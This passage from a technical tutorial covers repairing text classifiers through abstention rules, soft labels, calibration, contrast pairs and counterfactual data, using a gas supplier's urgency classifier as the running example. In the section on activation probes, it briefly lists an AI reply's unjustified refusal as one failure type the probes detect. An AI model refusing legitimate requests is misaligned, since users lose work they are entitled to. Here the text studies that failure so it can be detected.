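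But redrawing labels does not create polite danger reports, so danger and anger still occur together in every message. In the ridge classifier, redrawing therefore changes the size of the two weights but not their ratio. With equal scales, the gas leak scores exactly 0 after every redraw, so its estimated regret is also 0. George and colleagues warn that the estimate relies on the first classifier's probabilities, and that a classifier that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would appear to have no regret.

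Copies are more informative if they differ in choices the builder made arbitrarily. For example, copies with different scales for tone put the gas leak in different classes, which exposes the problem. Someone who fine-tunes an encoder can include several encoders, because ten copies of one encoder may all inherit the same flaw from its pretraining, as in the study by Yang and Park.

Shared errors are common even on ordinary test data. Two of the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained disagreed on only 6.9% of ordinary sentence pairs on average, but each copy was wrong on about 16%. At most half of the disagreements can be cases where only a given copy was wrong, so a second copy must also have been wrong on more than three quarters of a typical copy's errors. But the copies differed widely on the sentences with swapped words, and training ten of them would have given a clear warning.

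Lockfisch and colleagues also tested groups of two, five and ten copies that answered only when all members agreed. In most settings this made the remaining answers more accurate and more consistent between groups. On the chest X-rays, however, some errors remained because all the copies made them, even though the training set had 223,414 images. When copies learn from the same data, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

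Other signals can be added to the vote. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combine the copies' average score with a measure of how much each copy's output changes when its internal representation of the input changes slightly. They send cases with unstable results to an expert. In tests on fine-tuned language models, auditing a group of copies let far fewer errors through than auditing a single model, with a moderate increase in reviews. Like Lockfisch, they caution that copies can all be wrong even when they agree and their outputs are stable.

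### Disputed labels

If employees disagree about the April heating failure, the builder has to turn their votes into a training label. Suppose six of ten employees call it urgent. A majority vote records "urgent" and discards the other four votes, so the classifier learns to score the message as close to 1 as it would a burning boiler. A soft label keeps the proportion, and the cross-entropy for the message becomes

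−0.6·log(score) − 0.4·log(1 − score)

which is lowest when the score is 0.6.

The difference in accuracy tends to be small. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three tasks where people often disagree. They trained small networks on the output of frozen encoders, much as a builder would train a probe, and repeated each run with ten seeds. They also measured how far the predicted proportions were from the actual votes, using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

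| Task | Votes per item | Accuracy with majority labels | Accuracy with soft labels | Fall in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 13% |
| How polite is this text? | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 16% |
| What is in this ambiguous photo? | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 32% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on every task but clearly improved accuracy on only one. Singh and colleagues report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but the average calculated from their results is about 20%, and 32% is the figure for the photos alone. Training on soft labels also made the networks' uncertainty match people's more closely. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the network's entropy and that of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

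Soft labels improve calibration more. Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, so a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained networks on 8,000 small photos, each labelled by about 50 people. With majority labels, confidence and accuracy differed by 7.0 points on average. Soft labels reduced this to 1.9 points, while accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%, about as much as it varied between seeds.

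The small effect on accuracy is expected, because at a threshold of 0.5 a message with six votes out of ten gets the same class whether the classifier learned to score it 0.6 or 1. The score matters more when the threshold is different or when uncertain messages go to a person.

Most builders will have at most a handful of votes per message, which give a noisy estimate of what the whole staff thinks. If 60% of employees would call a message urgent, a majority of five random employees will say "can wait" 32% of the time. Soft labels inherit some of this noise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh instead presented one actual vote at a time, so the same photo might be labeled a cat in one pass through the data and a dog in the next. On average, this has the same effect on the loss as the soft label. With 5 to 50 votes per photo, models trained this way predicted the full vote slightly better than models trained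 on soft labels in all 12 comparisons. Each comparison used only five seeds, too few to be sure of any single result, and with the complete votes the methods did equally well.

Whether to keep the disagreement depends on its cause. Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target and the majority label distorts it. That is persuasive for politeness, which people perceive differently, but less so for a gas supplier, where someone has to decide whether a family with a baby can wait a week for heating. If two employees disagree because one counts a heating failure as urgent only in winter, the instructions have a gap, and a classifier that accurately reproduces the disagreement is of little use.

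The supplier can often run a trial to find out whether people disagree because the labeling rule is unclear or because their judgments differ. The supplier writes a clearer rule, for example that a heating failure is urgent whenever the household includes a baby, and asks the same people to label the messages again. If they now agree, the old labels for such messages need correcting. If they still disagree, soft labels record their views better. The supplier will also need to define where the rule applies, which matters when people label new examples.

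### Missing data and conflicting features

Soft labels don't help with the polite message about a gas leak, because the employees agreed on all 50 training messages and would agree on this one too. The remedy is to label messages with the missing combination of features. Further tuning of the penalty or the threshold can move the gas leak message into the right class, but only someone who already knows the right class can tell which direction to adjust them.

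When the combination has plenty of examples and people agree on the labels, adding a feature helps more than collecting more labels of the same kind. For the product reviews, a feature for the phrase "not good" solves a problem that no number of examples could solve with single-word features. In the boiler messages, the useful feature is whether the danger is still present. If smoke messages with both labels fall into the same entry of the table, reading a few from each class side by side is usually the quickest way to find what separates them.

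### When to pass a message to a person

Collecting new labels takes time, but a message about a gas leak needs an answer the same day. The classifier can abstain, which means passing the message to a person instead of classifying it. This requires deciding how uncertain the classifier must be before a review is worth its cost.

Suppose that an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, in whatever units the supplier prefers, and that the reviewer always gets it right. If the classifier is right with probability q, answering has an expected cost of 10(1 − q). Answering is cheaper than a review when

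10(1 − q) < 1, which means q > 0.9

so the classifier should abstain below 0.9. With an error cost E and a review cost R, it should abstain when q is below 1 − R/E. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied in 1957 when a program that reads printed characters should refuse to guess. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, a classifier with two classes should never abstain, since its preferred class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

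For the gas supplier the two kinds of error are far from equal. Let a missed emergency cost 100, a false alarm 10 and a review 1, and let p be the probability that the message is urgent. The expected costs are then

- 100p for the answer "can wait"
- 10(1 − p) for the answer "urgent"
- 1 for a review

Without reviews, "urgent" has the lower expected loss when 10(1 − p) < 100p, or p > 10/110 ≈ 0.09. The usual threshold of 0.5 is much too high for these losses. With reviews, "can wait" is the best answer only when p is below 0.01, and "urgent" only when p is above 0.9. A person should read everything in between.

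The April heating failure shows why the proportion of votes can matter. If three in ten employees call a message urgent, the majority label is "can wait", but missing an emergency is serious enough that a message with a 0.3 probability of being urgent should be reviewed.

### What rescaling the scores can and cannot fix

The cost rule needs probabilities, and a classifier's scores are often poor estimates of them. The gas supplier's first classifier, which puts most of its weight on anger, gives polite billing questions a score of 0.08. If that were the probability that such a question is urgent, the answer "can wait" would have an expected cost of 8, and a person would have to read every billing question. But none of these questions in the mailbox was ever urgent.

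Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It divides the sum inside the logistic function, z, by a number T before computing the score σ(z/T), and picks the T that fits a set of labelled examples best. The gas supplier would use more messages from its mailbox. Because the classifier gets all of them right, a smaller T always fits better:

| Message | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
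| Angry danger report | 0.92 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Furious complaint about a late bill (unseen) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Polite gas leak (unseen) | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Polite billing question | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At T = 0.5, the billing questions score below 0.01 and no longer need a review, but the gas leak still does. The correction makes the scores more accurate for the mailbox as a whole, but at T = 0.25 the gas leak also scores below 0.01, and the classifier files it under "can wait" without anyone reading it.

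In every column, the gas leak is less certain than the billing question. A supplier that reviews the least certain tenth of its mail would therefore reach the gas leak first, whatever T is. But a classifier with a weight of 0 for danger and 5 for anger also sorts the mailbox perfectly, and it gives both messages the same score, so no rescaling can separate them.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse abstention in terms of this order. Imagine a classifier that is right on 90% of its inputs. If it ranked its answers perfectly, all its errors would come last, so it could answer 90% of inputs without an error. If it answered 95%, it would be right on 90/95 of them, or 94.7%. The gap between this ideal and the actual accuracy has several sources, and they prove that it is no larger than the sum of five terms:

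gap ≤ label noise + model error + ranking error + sampling error + training and shift error

Label noise is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible classifier, including disputed labels. Model error arises when the model is too simple for the true rule, as when a model that uses only single words has to classify "not good". Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs and reviewing the wrong ones. Sampling error comes from measuring on a limited test set. The last term covers incomplete training and any difference between the test inputs and the training data. The terms affect one another, so a builder cannot measure each separately and add them up.

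With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, because σ(z/T) rises with z for any T. With more classes it can reorder some inputs, but the effect is limited. On photos in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap about the same. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most. Another common correction sorts scores into a few bins and gives each bin one value. This can make abstention worse, because the inputs in a bin become tied.

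They also suggest testing the ranking by training a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal features, which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the second model finds errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking could be improved. The gas supplier cannot run this test on its mailbox because the classifier makes no errors there.

### Confident errors under shift

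Abstention works best when new inputs resemble the training data. It fell further short of the ideal as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted photos more heavily, and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Unseen combinations also differ from the training data, so abstention could work less well on them too.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes on 16 frozen image encoders to classify satellite and aerial images. It then added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Confidence fell much less, and almost every probe became overconfident.

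The accuracy gained by setting aside the least confident 10% of images for review shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. For some encoders, accuracy on the remaining 90% was slightly lower than on the full set. On average, about one in ten corrupted images had both a large change in the encoder's representation and a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these answers.

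None of the usual corrections solved this problem. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images, since a builder might have no corrupted examples to use. At the third level of cloud, the average difference between confidence and accuracy rose after scaling from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for encoders pretrained on ordinary photos. Averaging five probes helped somewhat at this level, but it worsened the problem for one encoder at the fifth. A Gaussian-process probe, which represents a range of possible classifiers instead of one, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the difference between confidence and accuracy on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

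Five averaged probes differ less from one another than five averaged networks do, because the probes all read the same frozen features. If cloud causes the encoder to give a forest the features of a lake, every probe receives those features. This may explain why averaging looked better in the experiments by Rabanser and Papernot.

Heavy cloud is also a harsher test than a polite tone. At the highest level, clouds cover the entire image and a person might not recognise the scene either. The gas-leak message, by contrast, contains everything a reader needs. Motion blur is perhaps a fairer comparison, since average accuracy was still 47% at the highest level. Even so, a measure of how badly confidence ranks errors rose from 0.045 to 0.148. The corruptions were artificial and none of these experiments isolates unseen combinations, so the figures are not a basis for estimating how many polite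 danger reports an abstention rule would miss.

The supplier can measure that directly with the test messages it wrote for the empty entries. Besides overall accuracy, it needs to measure what share of the errors go to review. If the classifier gets 40 of 100 polite danger reports wrong, and 30 of those errors have scores outside the review range, abstention catches a quarter of the errors. The supplier can then widen the range until it catches most of them and measure how much staff time this would take, since the same range applies to every other message. For the classifier that uses tone alone, staff would have to read all the billing questions.

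### Distance from the training data

If confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs, an alternative is to measure how unfamiliar an input is. The classifier's internal features represent each message as a point in space, so one can compute how far a new message is from the training messages, or from the centre of the class the classifier chose.

On familiar data, distance to the centre of the predicted class is a worse signal of error than confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested both on a network that classifies small photos. By confidence, a random error looked more suspicious than a random correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 82% by distance and 88% by the two combined. The study used one training run and a deliberately simple measure of distance. Its photos were unaltered, so the result doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs.

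Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, did include unfamiliar inputs, such as drawings and corrupted photos of objects that the classifier had learned from ordinary photos. They also changed the distance measure. An input far from all training data is not necessarily an error, so they compare its distance to training examples that the classifier gets right with its distance to examples that it gets wrong. The table shows the average error rate over all possible shares of inputs answered, so lower is better:

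| Signal for abstention | Photos, supervised network | Photos, CLIP | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 5.4% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 5.6% | 9.8% | 21.3% |
| Distance to correct against wrong examples | 4.3% | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Margin between the top two classes, before conversion to probabilities | 4.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Margin and correct-against-wrong distance together | 4.0% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

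Plain distance did worse than the top probability in all three columns, and much worse on text. Comparing correct and wrong examples made distance useful for photos, especially when combined with the margin. For product reviews from new sources, the best combination reached 13.6%, hardly better than the 13.9% from the top probability alone.

A small text classifier would gain even less. With two classes, the top probability is σ(margin), so both rank inputs in the same order. Computing the distance that Heng and Soh propose also requires misclassified examples, and the gas supplier's mailbox contains none.

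Unseen combinations are difficult for any distance measure to detect, because each part of the input is familiar. If danger and tone were the only features, each recorded as +1 or −1, the polite gas leak message would be at a distance of 2 from the nearest training message and every message from the mailbox would be at 0, so distance would separate them perfectly. But real messages also differ in length, topic and wording. Two messages that differ in 50 other features of the same kind are √(4 · 50) ≈ 14.1 apart. A difference in tone as well increases this only to √(4 · 51) ≈ 14.3, which is too small a change to stand out among the other differences.

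An encoder may also place the unfamiliar input close to familiar ones. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that internal representations would be a better basis for abstention than confidence, but they did not test this. In their experiments, the encoders whose representations best kept their overall arrangement under corruption also tended to be the most overconfident, so a distance measure may be least informative for the encoders that most need an alternative to confidence.

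The table of combinations is a more direct signal for gaps that someone has already found. Another program, such as a language model with written instructions, marks each incoming message for danger and tone. Any message whose combination has no training examples goes to a person, whatever score the classifier gives it. A person then reviews the polite message about a gas leak even if the classifier confidently scores it as non-urgent. The rule depends on correct marks, so a person should check a sample of them, including some on messages that the program did not send to review.

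## Choosing and labelling the examples to add

An audit usually finds more failing combinations than a builder has time to repair at once. One way to rank them is by expected cost, which is the number of such inputs a month, times the error rate, times the cost of an error. With the earlier costs of 100 for a missed emergency and 10 for a false alarm, the gas supplier's list might look like this:

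| Combination | Messages a month | Error rate in the audit | Cost of an error | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, polite tone | 10 | 40% | 100 | 400 |
| No danger, angry tone | 60 | 50% | 10 | 300 |
| Danger already dealt with, angry tone | 5 | 60% | 10 | 30 |

The message counts have to come from a random sample of recent mail because the training set has no examples of the first two combinations. Where an error would be serious, the upper limit on the error rate is a better guide than the measured rate. If the classifier made no errors on 30 danger reports from business customers, its error rate could still be 10%. With 10 such reports a month, the expected cost could be as high as 100, which is more than the expected cost in the third row.

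Error rates can be a better guide than rarity to which examples to add. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a classifier that decides whether a person in a photo is wearing lipstick. Red hair and yellow hair were both rare, but the classifier did worse than average only on people with yellow hair. Adding generated photos with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding photos with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.81 points.

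The comparison supports diagnosing first, but less strongly than it appears to. Each group made up less than 5% of the 20,000 validation photos, so a fall of 0.81 points is a net change of about eight photos at most. The team also used the same validation photos to pick the failing groups and to measure the improvement. A group picked for its low accuracy will tend to improve after any retraining, because part of its low accuracy was bad luck.

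Xu and colleagues also found that targeting several rare features together helped. Adding photos that combined red hair, brown skin and a sad expression reduced the number of failing groups for another network from 10 to 4, while targeting sad expressions alone reduced it to 7.

### A batch that creates a new shortcut

The gas supplier's first priority is polite danger reports, so the obvious batch to add is 25 of them, all labelled "urgent". Suppose the colleague who writes them starts each one with an apology, such as "Sorry to bother you", and none of the 25 billing questions in the training set contains an apology. The rule "angry or apologetic means urgent" would then sort all 75 messages correctly without using danger.

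A ridge classifier will partly adopt this rule. Let danger be +1 or −1, and let anger and apology each be +3 or −3, because customers express both in several words at once. With a very weak L2 penalty, and a constant that the penalty leaves alone, training gives

score = 0.18 · danger + 0.27 · anger + 0.27 · apology + 0.82

The polite gas leak report now correctly scores +1. But the message "Sorry to bother you, could you send me a copy of my March bill?" scores −0.18 − 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.82 = +0.64, so the classifier labels it "urgent". It has learned to treat this polite phrasing as a sign of urgency. A test on polite danger reports alone would show perfect accuracy and miss this error.

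Adding another 25 messages solves the problem if they are apologetic billing questions labelled "can wait". The only weights that then fit all four groups exactly are 1 for danger and 0 for everything else. With these weights, the furious complaint about a late bill scores −1, although the training set still has no such message. This result is not guaranteed for a real classifier with thousands of word features, so the supplier should also write angry messages that involve no danger.

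### Contrast pairs

Any feature that the classifier should ignore has to occur under both labels. The simplest way to achieve this is to write contrast pairs, in which two messages differ in the feature that matters, have different correct labels and share everything else. A first batch for the gas supplier could contain these five pairs:

| Tone | "Urgent" | "Can wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Sorry to trouble you, but there's a smell of gas in our kitchen. Could someone have a look when convenient? | Sorry to trouble you, but there's a mistake on our March bill. Could someone have a look when convenient? |
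| Polite | Good morning. The carbon monoxide alarm in the hall keeps going off. Many thanks for any advice. | Good morning. The meter page on your website keeps logging me out. Many thanks for any advice. |
| Polite | Just to let you know that the smell of gas has come back since your engineer left. | Just to let you know that the smell of gas has gone since your engineer fixed the valve. |
| Angry | Third time I've written! The boiler is smoking and nobody picks up the phone. Useless. | Third time I've written! The boiler cover costs double and nobody picks up the phone. Useless. |
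| Angry | Your engineer left a pipe hissing in my cellar. What am I paying you for? | Your engineer left mud all over my carpet. What am I paying you for? |

Apologies, thanks and insults occur equally often in both columns. The third pair puts "smell of gas" under both labels, so the classifier cannot rely on that phrase alone to detect danger. The pairs also cover different topics, because five versions of the kitchen message would mostly teach the classifier about kitchens.

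Before training, the builder can count how often each word in the new batch occurs under each label. It is fine if "smoking" occurs only in urgent messages. But if "morning" occurs only in urgent messages, the writer has probably reused an opening and needs to add the word to a few messages that can wait.

### Why narrow edits can do harm

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, introduced this kind of training data on a large scale. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,440 film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones positive. The rewritten review had to be coherent, and the workers were to change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers then trained a small neural network on the originals, on the rewritten reviews, or on both:

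| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

In the second row, a network trained only on rewritten reviews did badly on ordinary ones, which is a reason to keep the old data when adding the new. The network in the third row did well, but the same group of workers rewrote both the training and test reviews, so the result can't show whether the network would do better on reviews from elsewhere.

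*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) later tested edited pairs on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Adding them to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. The edited pairs sometimes made the classifier less robust on examples designed to be difficult.

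Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. The classifier learns from an edit that the changed words matter, but it can also learn that the unchanged words do not. Suppose the gas supplier decides that a heating failure is urgent if there is a baby in the house. A writer takes "The heating has stopped and we have a baby" and changes the second half to "and we're away until May". If every pair follows this pattern, "the heating has stopped" occurs equally often under both labels and so appears irrelevant. The classifier may then label any message that mentions a baby "urgent", including a question about a bill.

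For a linear model, Joshi and He prove that edits covering only a small part of the relevant features can leave a larger error on new data than no edits at all. They also fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. The comparison model had a similar number of ordinary pairs:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
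|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved the model's performance on tests of that type but worsened it on the other two. A model trained on a broader type of edit, which replaced whole phrases, did better than the comparison model on both replaced and inserted words. Accuracy on another dataset rose when Joshi and He mixed more types of edit in a training set of the same size. They also found that the crowdworkers' edits had strengthened two shortcuts already present in the data, including treating negation words as a sign of contradiction.

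This is less of a problem for repair, because the gas supplier wants its classifier to handle a known combination, and narrow edits did raise accuracy on the kind of input they covered. But training on narrow edits may make the classifier worse at recognising other things that make a message urgent. Some messages in the batch should therefore differ more from their partners, in length, order and situation. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a model to rewrite film reviews in this looser way, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than edits made by hand.

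### How many examples, and of which kinds

Checkervarty has made the most detailed measurements of how many examples an activation probe needs. His probes detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. He had four language models write the training conversations and trained probes on samples of 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws for each size. He tested them on 14 separate sets with 6,462 conversations in all.

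Each test set represents one kind of conversation. For high-stakes situations, the four kinds are chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, and requests that involve software tools. Instruction following has six kinds, each with a different type of failure, such as an unjustified refusal or an answer that contradicts the supplied document.

His measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. To each learning curve he fitted the formula

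A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of training examples, L the starting level, U the level that the curve approaches and k its steepness. The number m is the half-gain size, the number of examples that brings half of the total improvement. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. The choice of test set, and with it the concept, explained 42% to 45% of the variation in m (on a logarithmic scale). The language model that wrote the data, the model being probed and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%.

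One might suspect that following instructions is simply harder to detect. To find out, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on conversations of its own kind, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. These are the medians for generated conversations:

| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
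| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| Share of the improvement that remains without the own kind | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| AUROC on the other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

All three concepts need about the same small number of examples when the examples are of the right kind. The difference in the second row is large because one kind of example can replace another for high-stakes situations, but hardly at all for instruction following. Training a probe on high-stakes medical records gives it most of what it needs to recognise high-stakes chatbot conversations, but training it on unjustified refusals does little to help it recognise answers that contradict a document. Real conversations gave the same order, with half-gain sizes of 9 to 17 for examples of the right kind.

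The half-gain size gives only half of the improvement, so finishing the repair takes more examples. If k = 1, the formula gives 80% of the improvement at four times the half-gain size and 90% at nine times, or 40 and 90 examples for a kind with a half-gain size of 10. Checkervarty used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a half-gain size of 10 means about five of each.

### The transfer test

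The last row of the table comes from a test that a builder can run before deciding how much to collect:

1. List the K kinds of input that the label covers.
2. Collect or generate a few dozen examples of each kind, with both labels, and mark each with its kind.
3. Train a classifier on one kind and measure its AUROC on the others. Repeat this for each kind and take the median, T.
4. Estimate how many times more examples the whole mixture needs than a single kind:

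R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If training on one kind is enough for all the others, T is 1 and R is 1. If training on one kind gives results no better than guessing on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K, because each kind needs its own examples. Suppose the gas supplier lists five kinds of emergency: gas smells, carbon monoxide alarms, smoke, water leaks, and heating failures in homes with a baby. Suppose also that each kind has a half-gain size of 10. With T = 0.95, R is 1 + 8 · 0.05 = 1.4, so the mixture's half-gain size is about 14. With T = 0.6, R is 4.2 and the mixture's half-gain size is about 42.

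The rule is only a rough guide, and its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets of real conversations and 8 of 13 sets of generated ones. It separated concepts that need little data from those that need a lot, but T did not predict which kind within a concept would need the most data. The half-gain sizes are also uncertain. For a third of the usable learning curves, the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten, so only the medians are informative.

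Checkervarty also trained his probes from scratch, and his kinds are types of conversation, not combinations of danger and tone. The urgency task resembles his high-stakes concept, where training on almost any kind of example helped with the other kinds. But that transfer would not protect the supplier if the urgent examples of every kind were all angry. Once the contrast pairs exist, the supplier can run the same test on tone by training on the angry messages with both labels and testing on the polite ones.

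A supplier may start with only three or four real polite danger reports. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on similarly few spam examples and found that many negative examples helped. Training on all the harmless emails, rather than just enough to match the number of spam examples, raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by an average of 0.045. When the task was detecting dishonest answers, training on all 340 honest ones raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negative ones made almost no difference to AUROC.

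They also had a language model write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples with generated spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned to detect the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical. With four real reports, the gas supplier might add four to eight generated ones, but not eighty. The extra "can wait" messages are easy to collect, though they should include polite and angry ones.

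### Writing, retrieving or generating

Writing examples by hand gives the most control but takes the most time. The workers who rewrote film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues spent about five minutes and earned $0.65 per review. At that speed, one person would need a little over eight hours to write 100 messages, though messages to a gas supplier are usually shorter than film reviews.

The alternative is to look for real examples. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) started with 1,031 photos that an image classifier had got wrong. They collected 952,022 photos from Flickr by searching for the names of 160 difficult classes, so the search term served as an unreliable label. For each misclassified photo they then picked the 46 most similar Flickr photos with the same label, 47,426 in all, and retrained the classifier from the beginning:

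| Photos added | Accuracy on other photos that the old classifier got wrong | Accuracy on the usual test photos of the 160 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| The whole pool (952,022) | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| A random selection (47,426) | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| The most similar photos (47,426) | 29.6% | 64.6% |

Adding the whole pool repaired some errors but lowered the score on the usual test by almost 14 points. The random selection had the same unreliable labels but caused no comparable drop, so the harm seems to depend on how much noisy data the builder adds. Choosing similar photos had the largest effect on the failures.

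A gas supplier with years of unlabelled mail could search it in the same way, using the polite gas-leak message as the query. However, Singla and colleagues found that the nearest photos showed the same object much more often than the same setting. The supplier's search may likewise return messages about gas in any tone, most of them angry. Someone will then have to pick out the polite ones, and retrieval cannot help if the archive contains none.

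Generated examples are cheap and can show any combination, but they vary greatly in quality. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, compared several ways of editing film reviews to create additional training data. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 77.9% without edits and 92.7% with human edits. Edits from one automatic method reduced it to 61.4%, while the best version of their own method reached 93.1%. Human edits were much better than generated ones for the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. When the edits changed the second sentence, human edits raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, while the best generated edits raised it only to 44.1%.

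Their method would be dangerous in a repair because it revises a text until a classifier gives the desired label, then records the new text with that label. If the gas supplier wanted a "can wait" version of an angry gas-leak report and used its own faulty classifier to check the label, making the report polite would be enough. The method would then add the polite report to the training set as "can wait", even though it still described a gas leak.

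The judge should therefore be independent of the classifier under repair. In *SafeFix*, a separate vision-language model checked whether each generated photo had the intended hair colour or expression and still fitted its label, and 70% to 80% of the photos passed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure for text. A language model judges each rewrite, and simple programs check, among other things, that both the text and the intended feature have changed and that the rewrite has 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the original. The length limit matters because length would become a shortcut if the generator always made urgent messages longer.

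Checking the edits seems worthwhile. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), classifiers of opinions about one aspect of a product or service had an accuracy of 87.2% on the ordinary test and 62.8% on edited pairs without added data. Adding edits from a plain prompt raised these to 87.6% and 68.7%, and adding edits that had passed a validation step raised them to 88.4% and 74.6%. Most of the benefit was on the edited pairs, so a builder who looked only at the ordinary test would have seen little reason to add the edits.

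Filtering cannot add variety that the generator's output lacks. In Checkervarty's experiments, probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated conversations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Generating more conversations from the same prompt did not close the gap, but a more specific prompt often helped. For instruction following, listing the kinds of conversation in the prompt raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators.

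Examples can also come from a combination of sources. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) retrieves material, generates edits from it and then filters them. The gas supplier could take real polite messages about bills from its archive, have a language model add a mention of a danger to half of them, and ask employees to write the cases that the model handles badly.

### Labelling the batch

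A message written to fit a label may not actually fit it. Two people other than the writer should therefore label each message without seeing the intended label, the classifier's score or each other's answer. Shuffling the batch also helps, because a labeller who sees both halves of a contrast pair together can guess which one is meant to be urgent. Retrieved messages should be labelled in the same way even if they already have a label, because sometimes the existing label is wrong and the classifier is right.

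A second labeller removes most careless errors. If each person mislabels 5% of messages at random, two people both mislabel 0.25% of messages and agree on 90.5%, so only about 0.3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. This calculation doesn't apply to misleading messages, because both people may make the same mistake.

In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, three new workers checked each edited sentence pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The gas supplier should read its rejected messages before discarding them, because some may reveal another gap in the labelling rule.

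### Setting part of it aside

The last step before training is to divide the batch into training and test sets. The supplier needs at least 30 polite danger reports for testing, as in the audit, so if it has 60, half should stay out of the training set. Both messages of a contrast pair should go in the same set, as should all messages based on the same original. Otherwise the classifier could pass the test by recognising a sentence it was trained on. If several people wrote the messages, keeping all of one writer's messages for testing shows whether the repair extends to wording outside the training set.

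The known failures should be divided even earlier, before anyone uses them to search for or write new examples. Singla and colleagues used 1,031 misclassified photos to choose their training data and kept 719 others for testing. After retraining, the classifier got 36.3% of the first group right and 29.6% of the second, although it had trained on neither. A classifier trained on a random selection instead did slightly better on the second group than on the first, so the second group was not harder in general. Accuracy on the failures used to choose the training data therefore overstated how well the repair worked on other failures.

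## How added examples change the classifier

After setting aside the test messages, the supplier can retrain the classifier. For a ridge classifier, a short formula gives the effect of each added message on every score. The formula also helps explain why repairs of larger models succeed or fail.

### Wrong, then split, then right

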